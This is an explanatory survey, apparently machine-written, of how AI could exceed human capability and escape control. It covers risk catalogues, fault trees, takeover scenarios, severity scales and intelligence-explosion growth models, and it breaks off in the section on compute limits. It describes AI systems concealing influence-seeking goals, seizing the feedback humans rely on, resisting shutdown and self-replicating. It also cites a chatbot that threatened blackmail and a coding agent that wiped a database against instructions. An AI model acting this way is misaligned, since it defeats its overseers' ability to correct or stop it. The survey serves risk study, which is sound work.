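# Pathways by which AI could exceed human capability and control: scenarios, evidence and expert forecasts

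## What it means for AI to exceed human capability and control

Artificial intelligence (AI) exceeds human capability at a task when it does the task better than people can. It exceeds human control when people can no longer direct it, correct it or switch it off. Concern about losing control is nearly as old as computer science. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI now includes loss of control among the four systemic risks that developers have to assess. Researchers have described many ways it could happen, and some have tried to estimate the probability of each.

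### Two thresholds

A system can exceed human capability while staying under human control, or escape control without exceeding human capability. The program that beat a world champion at the board game Go was better at Go than any human, but its developers could stop or delete it at any time. A computer virus has few, if any, general abilities, yet once it has spread, nobody can recall every copy. A chatbot that drafts a clumsy letter and waits for its user to fix it has neither exceeded human capability nor escaped control. The usual example of a system that does both is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells it. A machine far more intelligent than people, whose sole task is to make as many paperclips as possible, turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering.

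The virus is an example of the combination that people most easily overlook. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around this combination. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, a person or group needs the ability to choose and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose own goals do not diverge too far from the goals of the whole. Any of these can fail separately, so people can lose control without an AI gaining it. If faulty software keeps tripping the breakers on a power grid, the operators have lost control of the grid, but the software does not control it in any useful sense.

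On this account, control also comes in levels and belongs to particular people or groups, so a company may keep control of a product while its customers lose control of something they care about. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superhuman level can cause people to lose some control, and that this has long been possible. That is probably right, but a definition broad enough to include every failed software rollout does not single out the irreversible losses of control that most writers on the subject have in mind.

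Keeping the thresholds separate helps in interpreting forecasts. A predicted date for AI that outperforms people at most work is not a predicted date for losing control of it, and control is not guaranteed even while AI remains far less capable than people.

### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control, in the narrower sense, is a state in which AI systems operate outside human direction, with no clear way to regain it. This is close to the wording of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter test, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code, in the text that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and permanence does not come into it. A model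 that its operator cannot stop for one afternoon arguably meets the Code's wording and fails both of the others. (Some researchers avoid drawing a single line and grade losses by how severe and how lasting they are.)

Definitions also differ over whose control counts. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* require the system to be outside *anyone's* control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. If a thief steals a model and runs it, the developer has lost control of that copy, but the thief still controls it.

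*Active* loss of control means that AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by concealing what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed a system to do this, but researchers more often discuss cases that nobody intended. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions, all of which must hold. The system must have capabilities sufficient to defeat oversight, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. A system with both the capabilities and the propensity would not meet the conditions if it had no way out of a sealed test environment.

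In the *passive* form, people cede control without any AI system having to resist them. They hand important decisions to systems whose reasoning is too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to supervise, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like, since a rival that delegates may pull ahead.

The psychology behind the passive form is fairly well documented. "Automation bias" is the tendency to rely on automated outputs and discount contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did a labelling task. They were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The report also describes a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect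 tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. These effects are small, possibly reversible and limited to single workplaces. They make the mechanism credible but don't show whether it could operate across a whole society, a possibility the report treats as highly speculative.

Researchers differ on whether to count both forms as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts the two under one heading, while Uuk and colleagues leave the passive form out of their assessment. Two experts who give different probabilities for "loss of control" may be estimating different events.

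### Other terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive or economic work people can do. Casper and colleagues use a slightly lower threshold, "most cognitive work", and take this to include most of the economically valuable work that people can do remotely. Choosing "most" rather than "nearly all" may change the predicted arrival date of AGI by years. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

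*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It could be fast or slow, and a faster takeoff would leave people less time to notice and fix problems. One possible cause of a fast takeoff is an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intend. It is distinct from loss of control, though people often treat the two as the same. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but a misaligned system may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. For example, an early version of one well-known chatbot threatened a philosophy professor with blackmail. It was misaligned because nobody had wanted it to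 do this, but its developer could still change it.

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems come to make the most consequential decisions about the future, in pursuit of goals people would not endorse. This is a much larger event than losing control of one program. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power.

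An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control does not necessarily lead to one. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* offers the analogy of computer viruses, which have spread across the internet almost irreversibly without bringing it down. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), extinction or catastrophe will not always follow even where regaining control is impossible, although the likely futures range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity and would last indefinitely. Someone can therefore think, without contradiction, that misalignment is very likely, active loss of control fairly unlikely and an existential catastrophe a remote possibility.

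### Catalogues, scenarios, forecasts and surveys

Writing on these dangers takes several forms, which readers tend to confuse. A *catalogue* lists and organises what could happen. A *scenario* describes how it could happen, event by event. A *forecast* estimates how likely a defined event is by a given date. A *survey* gathers many people's answers, which may be forecasts, rankings or plain opinions.

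Suppose a catalogue lists "AI agents copy themselves to servers without permission". A scenario based on this entry would specify a company, a year, the task the agents were doing and why nobody noticed. A forecast would give the probability of a checkable event by a deadline, such as a 2% chance that by 2035 copies of an AI system will have run for a year on machines whose owners were trying to remove them. For a survey, a researcher would ask several hundred experts for that probability and publish the median answer and the spread.

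Each conversion loses something. A catalogue entry is broad, so it is more likely to come true in some form, but people may never agree on whether it has. A scenario is easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as written, because every added detail also has to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking about an outcome that many stories share, but they then learn little about which story the respondents had in mind. Adding up the probabilities of a catalogue's entries gives a correct total only if the entries exclude one another, and they seldom do.

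Uuk and colleagues examined 19 recent experimental studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, in models released up to mid-2025. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists and points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, above all in how far laboratory results carry over to ordinary use. This rating describes the strength of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. Probabilities are hard to estimate because there is no series of past cases to count. Casper and colleagues describe the assessment of this risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, even though recent experiments have made it more concrete.

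### From one story to many

In the oldest well-known version of the idea, humans lose control passively, without a machine revolt. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler proposed in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. In his account, humans become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines treat them kindly because they need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

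Samuel Butler developed the theme of machines taking control in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Turing later cited when he wrote about the same possibility. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning in which Turing already distinguished between machines exceeding human capability and machines escaping human control. Turing thought that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, humanity as a species should "feel greatly humbled".

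In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the mechanism that later writers took up. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He mentioned control only in that proviso and gave no argument that it would hold.

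Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about that proviso. The Oxford Martin School (2014), announcing the book, summarized its thesis: just as the fate of many species now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves, humanity's fate would come to depend on a superintelligence, though humans have the advantage of moving first. Burden et al. summarize the case made in that period. A sudden jump in AI progress produces one goal-directed system able to dominate the world, and almost any goal would give that system reason to acquire resources without limit, with disastrous results. On this argument, building it leads to catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

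From about 2018, researchers examined each step of that argument. Paul Christiano objected to the sudden jump because a new technology usually follows slightly worse versions of itself, especially when many people are trying to build it. Eric Drexler questioned the assumption of a single system and expected a large number of AI services, each doing a bounded task. Ben Garfinkel objected to inferring what actual systems will be like from the range of possible designs. Most possible combinations of open and shut windows on an aeroplane include some open ones, but airliners fly with their windows shut because engineers choose the design. Burden et al. think the worry survives these objections, because the argument does not need a sudden jump and the other objections leave it at least plausible.

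Writers no longer assume a single scenario. Burden et al. describe four prominent ones. In two of them, one system rapidly becomes superintelligent. In the other two, many systems improve gradually while people hand them more of the work of companies and governments. Within each pair, the cause of the trouble is either a training objective that poorly represented what people wanted or an unrelated goal that a system picked up during training. Scenarios with one dominant system or actor are now called *unipolar*, and those with many are called *multipolar*.

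Other researchers proposed dangers that don't require misaligned AI, including deliberate misuse, nuclear instability as AI changes weapons and sensors, and a decline in humanity's ability to deliberate competently. One survey of prominent researchers in the field, which Burden et al. cite, found considerable disagreement about which scenarios were most likely, and most respondents were highly uncertain about their own estimates.

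## How the catalogues of pathways are built

Researchers have organised the pathways to loss of control into grids, trees, tables of stories and graded scales. The structure affects which pathways a reader can compare, which are left out, and whether anyone can later assign them probabilities.

### Sorting by cause

Most catalogues sort dangers by cause. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a grid with two rows and four columns. The rows show whether a system became dangerous before or after deployment. The columns show why: someone made it dangerous on purpose, someone made a mistake, something in its environment changed it, or it changed itself. A military robot belongs under "on purpose, before deployment". If a hacker reverses the goal of a medical AI so that it maximises cancer cases, that belongs under "on purpose, after deployment".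 A cosmic ray that flips a crucial bit in a computer's memory belongs under "environment, after deployment".

Some cells in the grid contain more plausible dangers than others. The main example for "environment, before deployment" is an AI that astronomers decode from an extraterrestrial signal, which seems to have been included mainly to fill the cell. Yampolskiy considered deliberate design the worst case, since a malicious designer can build in every other fault too. He also conceded that most problems fit several categories, and that the distinction between before and after deployment is less clear for a system that keeps rewriting itself.

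*The AI risk repository* (2024), an MIT database compiled from earlier frameworks, used the grid as the starting point for its classification of causes, partly because the grid was simple and widely cited. The repository also classifies risks by subject, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. This second classification separates the two forms of loss of control, placing AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes under the safety of AI systems, and overreliance and the loss of human agency under human-computer interaction.

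Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) sorted pathways by who is accountable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists their six types: diffusion of responsibility, "bigger than expected", "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. Responsibility is diffuse when so many parties contributed that none of them answers for the result. An AI product is "bigger than expected" if it has a large effect on society that its makers never foresaw, and "worse than expected" if they intended a large effect and it turned out harmful. Wilful indifference means that the makers knew about the harm and carried on. These types are useful to legislators, who need to know whom a rule should bind. However, the same machine doing the same damage can fall under three different types depending on what its makers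 knew, and outsiders may never find that out.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, proposed four sources of catastrophic risk in 2023. In the summary that CAIS published, they are:

- malicious use, such as engineered pandemics, propaganda and mass surveillance;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and states to hurry development and hand over control;
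- organisational risks, meaning accidents, leaks and thefts at the organisations that build AI;
- rogue AIs, which pursue flawed goals, seek power or resist shutdown.

The four categories are easy to remember, and CAIS proposes separate remedies for each. It recommends restricted access and legal liability for malicious use, safety regulation and international coordination for the AI race, and outside testing and better information security for organisational risks.

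### Breaking a catastrophe into conditions

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards. Engineers use them for nuclear power plants. The disaster is at the top, the events and conditions that could produce it branch out below, and logic gates connect each layer to the one above. An AND gate requires every condition below it to hold, while an OR gate requires only one.

The risk analysts Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for one kind of disaster. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, it becomes superintelligent, it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and it uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

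- superintelligence is achievable by self-improvement;
- someone builds the seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it.

If any one of these is missing, this particular catastrophe does not happen.

An OR gate lower in the tree shows how probabilities would combine. Containment of a superintelligence fails if its developers never set any up or if the AI escapes. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. If there is a 30% chance that the developers use no containment, and a 50% chance that the AI escapes when they do use it, the chance of failure is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65, or 65%. Adding 30% and 50% gives 80%, which is too high because it also applies the 50% chance of escape to cases with no containment.

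One layer up, this 65% is combined with the chance that "takeoff limits" fail, which are measures to stop an AI from improving itself all the way to superintelligence. The paper describes the gate joining the two inconsistently, as an OR in one sentence and as an AND in the next. If takeoff limits have a 60% chance of failing, an AND gate puts the chance that containment as a whole fails at 0.6 × 0.65, or 39%. An OR gate puts it at 1 − (0.4 × 0.35), or 86%, if the two failures are independent. The AND reading makes more sense, since an AI that never becomes superintelligent does not need superintelligence containment. Still, the two results differ by more than a factor of two with the same inputs, so an error in the structure can distort the result more than a poor estimate can.

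Barrett and Baum acknowledged that in some places they did not know which gate was right. For example, it was not known whether safe goals built in before takeoff would be sufficient or whether developers would also have to keep correcting the AI during takeoff, so they labelled that gate "AND/OR?" and suggested assigning each reading its own probability.

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate can also give too low a figure when the failures share a cause. Suppose containment fails in half of all projects and goal safety fails in half. If the failures are unrelated, both occur in a quarter of projects. If the same hurried developers neglect both, both could occur in as many as half.

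A follow-up paper, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017), applied the model to a dispute between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two disagreed about, among other things, whether an AI could develop values for itself that humans would consider desirable. Differences in expert judgment had a large effect on the estimated risk. The analysis could not show who was right, but it traced a general disagreement about the danger to a few specific quantities, which is probably the best use of a fault tree when data are lacking.

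The tree leaves out a good deal because Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the assumption, that an AI able to dominate humanity is not in itself a catastrophe. Samuel Butler's scenario, in which kindly machines keep people as people keep horses, would therefore never reach the top of the tree, even though humans would have lost control permanently.

Safety engineers have a different objection, that analysts using component-based methods look for parts that break. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* instead applies a method that models a controller, the process it controls, and the sensors and actuators that connect them. Such a system may become dangerous through interactions between its parts, even if every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to. A fault tree can include these interactions, but only if the analysts who build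 it have already thought of them.

### Comparing whole stories

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin (2021) compared other people's stories about AI takeover by speed, number of AI systems involved and type of misalignment. Misalignment is *outer* if the training objective rewarded the wrong thing, and *inner* if the system picked up some other goal during training.

| Story | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | What happens |
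|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (two versions) | Fast | One | Outer in one version, inner in the other | One system gains capability so quickly that it takes over before anyone can respond. |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Autonomous AI organisations spread within months, build their own infrastructure and then take control. |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer | People delegate more and more to systems that pursue measurable targets, until they can no longer steer. |
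| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | Systems with hidden influence-seeking goals cooperate for years, then stop cooperating during a crisis. |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer | People patch each visible failure, but AI systems finally seize the sensors and feedback by which people judge them. |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer | Automated companies come to serve one another and escape human direction. |
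| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Either | One project builds up a lead through steady progress until its AI can dominate the rest. |

Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) did much to establish the slow scenarios. Its first part rests on the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. A city can train a system to reduce reported crimes far more easily than to make residents safe, and one way to reduce reports is to discourage people from making them. In this scenario, as such systems take over more of business, law and government, the measured results keep improving while the things they were supposed to measure get worse, and people find it increasingly hard to notice the decline or do anything about it. This happens without a coup and need not end in extinction.

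In the second part, training happens to produce systems that have influence as a goal. Behaving well serves that goal, because people then keep these systems and give them more to do, so tests do not weed them out. Then, under the stress of a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, many systems fail or stop cooperating at around the same time, and people have grown too dependent on them to recover. Measurable targets and heavy delegation are enough for the first part, and both are already common. The second also needs systems that conceal their goals over long periods, which is a much stronger assumption.

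How fast a scenario unfolds largely determines what else its author must assume. A fast scenario requires an extraordinary jump in capability but very little bad judgment afterwards, because people have no time to make decisions. A slow scenario can involve less capable AI, but its author must explain, usually by pointing to competition, why companies and governments keep deploying dangerous systems despite years of warnings. Evidence about how quickly AI research can accelerate therefore matters mostly for fast scenarios, while evidence about how regulators respond to accidents matters mostly for slow ones.

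The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* summarizes it, a decisive loss of control is an overt and quick takeover, while in the accumulative form, AI-related threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers the loss. This resembles the division by speed but is not the same, because an accumulative catastrophe may build up over decades and then happen in an afternoon. The second part of Christiano's story fits the accumulative form well, but the first part fits less well because it has no trigger.

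Chin models each pathway more briefly, as a chain from a hazard to an event to a consequence. In the chain for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI (the hazard) creates bioweapons and builds drones (the event), and humans go extinct (the consequence). In the chain for gradual loss of control, AI with general capabilities displaces human labour, and people lose autonomy. Four more chains cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, environmental damage and war between states.

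The chains are useful for finding places to intervene. In the sudden case, Chin puts most of the safeguards before anyone has built the superintelligence. In the gradual case, the hazard is capable AI itself, which almost everyone wants, so early safeguards are hard to justify and most have to come later, in how society absorbs the technology. The historical parallels are less convincing. Chin compares gradual loss of control with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and rebounded in under half an hour. Automated trading had spread over years, but nobody lost control permanently. As Chin acknowledges, each chain also represents only one scenario for its risk. The one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction.

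### Grading by severity and by warning signs

More recent schemes grade events on a scale and pay less attention to causes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wanted a definition of loss of control that officials could use. For *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate what they would cost.

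They plotted the 12 on two axes. *Severity* covers how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* covers how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From the plot they derived three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure they adapted from an American government threshold for events of national importance.
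- *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were classified as Bounded, four as Strict and none as Deviation. All four Strict scenarios were extinction scenarios. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not use the term "loss of control" for today's small failures, such as a coding agent that wipes a database against instructions.

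The plot gives that conclusion little support, though it may be sensible. The team plotted only scenarios whose cost they could estimate, which favours dramatic events over slow ones, and they excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain. They also used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so every point lies on a diagonal line and the plot cannot show a loss that is small but permanent, or ruinous but brief. The team acknowledges that severity and persistence are not always equivalent and that cost may not be the perfect proxy.

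Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, grade the warning signs that come before a disaster. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and borrowed their method from intelligence agencies. An *indicator* is a kind of behaviour that would point towards loss of control, and an *indication* is a documented case of it. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training), and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Above a baseline of Level 0, at which nobody has observed any of these, there are five levels:

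- Level 1: indications appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: incidents show a consistent pattern across deployments, or two or more indicators appear together.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, systems conceal what they do, or measurable harm has occurred.
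- Level 5: control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world has reached. They report that all seven indicators have appeared in both experiments and real deployments, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 by their own criteria. The rest of the scale is hard to apply because many of its criteria contain "and/or". If a single coding assistant hides a mistake and costs a company money, the case could be Level 2, as an isolated incident, or Level 4, as concealment with measurable harm.

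### One case under four schemes

In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized lender hands loan approvals and hiring to AI agents. The agents do more or less what the managers asked, and more cheaply than the company's competitors can. Over six years the loan officers and recruiters leave, and the company does not replace them. Then an audit shows that the agents have been turning down sound applicants from certain towns. The managers decide to withdraw the agents. The agents don't resist, but the managers can't do without them, because nobody at the company knows how to assess a loan any more and the agents hired most of the current staff to work alongside agents. The losses come to $200 million.

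The table below classifies the case, along with two variations on it.

| Scheme | As described | If the agents had learned to hide the rejections | If hundreds of lenders had done the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, after deployment | Independently, after deployment | By mistake, after deployment |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected | Worse than expected | Diffusion of responsibility |
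| CAIS | AI race | Rogue AIs | AI race |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation | Bounded, once losses pass about $1.4 billion |

Even the first column is debatable. If the bias came from the training data, the mistake happened before deployment. If the managers had known about the rejected applicants for years, the case would fall under Critch and Russell's "wilful indifference" type. If the lender faced no real competition and neglected its audits, "organisational risk" would be a better label than "AI race".

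The schemes also suggest different remedies. Someone who classifies the case as a mistake will look for better testing and design, whereas someone who attributes it to the AI race will want rules that bind every lender, so that careful lenders do not lose business. Concealment by the agents completely changes the answer in two schemes and does not affect it in the other two.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the case matters. Its cost makes it a Deviation, a category that Stix and colleagues set aside for the rest of their report because they consider such events relatively easy to contain. But the difficulty in this case is that the company cannot undo what it has done, and a single cost estimate does not show that a low-cost loss is persistent.

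The outcome in the last column is also worse than the sum of the individual losses. One lender can recover by hiring experienced loan officers from its rivals, but this is no longer possible once every lender has automated, because there are none left to hire.

### Common ground and weak points

The catalogues agree that serious harm doesn't require anyone to intend it, that AI pursuing the wrong goals is only one route among several, and that in most routes human decisions about design, deployment and oversight contribute heavily to the harm. It is unclear how much this agreement is worth, because the authors drew on one another's work. The MIT team adapted Yampolskiy's grid, and Barrett and Baum took much of their detail from Bostrom. Chin chose six risks because people commonly discuss them, and Stix and colleagues worked from existing literature. Catalogues compiled this way are likely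 to miss pathways that nobody has written about, and may all include a pathway because one influential author made it popular.

Overlap between categories is common. Soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, a developer used it to run ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity, which it was not capable of doing. CAIS treats the episode as malicious use, but the agent would also have been a rogue AI if it had escaped its developer's control. Overlap does no harm in a checklist and may even help, since two headings give a reader two chances to notice a danger. It is a problem for anyone who wants to count incidents or divide a total risk among categories.

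Many lists also mix causes with outcomes. The repository's subdomains include competitive dynamics, which is a cause, and loss of human agency, which is a result. Chin lists weapons of mass destruction and sudden loss of control as separate risks, although the model of sudden loss of control itself involves bioweapons. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the two. Their causes are autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, which closely match Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources. Their endpoints are human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Between these causes and endpoints are steps such as the spread of the damage, people's failure to stop it and failure to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. An experiment in which a model deceives its testers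 supports an early step but has almost no bearing on whether survivors could rebuild.

Hardly any of these catalogues contain probabilities. Chin, Stix and colleagues, and Sienicki and Sienicki all leave them out deliberately. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority, but their levels offer no means of telling 5% from 0.05%. A fault tree can take numbers directly, though Barrett and Baum's covers only one narrow catastrophe. The entries in the other schemes are too loosely defined to forecast as they stand. (Researchers have since asked experts to rate the repository's 24 subdomains, which sidesteps part of the problem.)

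Nobody has shown that any of the catalogues is complete. A grid can have a cell for every possible event without anyone having thought of everything that belongs in those cells. Kyle Kilian's grid generates scenarios by combining conditions, so it can produce ones that nobody has written, but only from the conditions Kilian chose to include. The lender case is a useful test because it is ordinary. It falls outside Barrett and Baum's tree because it involves no superintelligence. It also need not set off any of the Institute for Security and Technology's seven indicators, because the agents neither deceive anyone nor drift from their task.

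Barrett and Baum acknowledged the gap by adding boxes marked "other" throughout their tree, for other kinds of seed AI, other attempts to make goals safe, and other failures. Anyone who fills in the tree must also assign a number to each of these boxes, without even a scenario to base it on.

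## Growth models of AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers have modelled the intelligence explosion mathematically more than any other pathway in the catalogues. I. J. Good's machine-designing machines would set one off only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. If ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows down, however clever the machines are. Growth models express that condition as a number, which researchers can try to estimate.

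### From research assistant to research workforce

The process would begin when a company trains a system that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing code or finding out why an experiment crashed. The researchers get more done, so the company's next system arrives sooner and can do more of the work. Eventually AI does all of it, including choosing what to try next. From then on, research effort depends on how many copies of the system the company's chips can run, rather than how many people it can hire. Every improvement in the software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones. Nothing in this loop would make it stop at the level of the best human researchers, and the company could also use these systems to improve AI's other skills.

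How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on whether it does all of the work. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their old pace. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so research could go at most five times as fast. Partial automation can therefore give a large speed-up, but the limit rises only as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, which are likely to be the hardest to automate.

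### The model

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. In it, A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of computation achieves. When A doubles, one chip can do what two chips did before. The growth rate of A is proportional to research effort to the power λ (lambda), multiplied by A to the power −β (minus beta). λ is the return to research effort. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the growth rate, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

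Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A, and the two powers combine:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which researchers usually express as a ratio, r = λ/β, greater than 1. The table shows three cases in which β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months.

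| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 15% longer | Same length | 13% shorter |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 21 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| First ten doublings together | 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| All doublings, however many | No limit | No limit | 3.9 years |

The last entry comes from summing a shrinking series of doubling times. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, times as long as the one before, so all of them together take 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. Even at r = 0.8, where there is no explosion, software still becomes about a thousand times better in ten years.

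The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and λ − β determines how sharply. If β is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first, nearly twice the earlier total. People who agree on r can therefore still disagree about whether governments would have two years or six to react.

Taken literally, the model implies that software becomes infinitely good in under four years. This is impossible because any task needs some minimum amount of computation, which limits efficiency. Good ideas may also run out long before that limit, in which case r falls as the software improves and eventually drops below 1. Testing also takes time, since researchers cannot confirm that a new idea works until they have tested it, and training a large model takes weeks or months. The model is a reasonable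 guide to the first few doublings at most, and the practical question is how many of them happen before one of these limits slows progress.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with past improvement in software. When research effort grows steadily over a long period, each doubling of effort goes with r doublings of software quality. If effort in a field doubled twice while its software became eight times as efficient (three doublings), r was about 1.5.

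Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, published estimates of this kind for several fields in 2024. Its estimates were about 0.8 for computer chess and about 1.4 for image recognition, both with wide margins of error. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, built on this work in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In another Forethought paper from the same year, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the effects of full automation, using starting values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would take place in under one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would.

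Those percentages are only as reliable as the range for r, which includes both a fizzle and an extremely rapid explosion. The historical estimates are also probably too high for this purpose, because past researchers had increasing computing power. An estimate that credits all their progress to human effort will overstate what extra effort can achieve when the number of chips stays the same.

The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, avoids a single fixed r. It treats the coding work in AI research separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Once AI has automated both, progress accelerates if AI's taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This is a useful refinement because coding and taste are improving at very different rates. The drawback is that taste is much harder to measure than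 code. (METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the model, by a researcher at METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems.)

### Compute and experiments

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research takes chips as well as thinking, because people test ideas by training models. A million AI systems doing research on the chips that once served a thousand human researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

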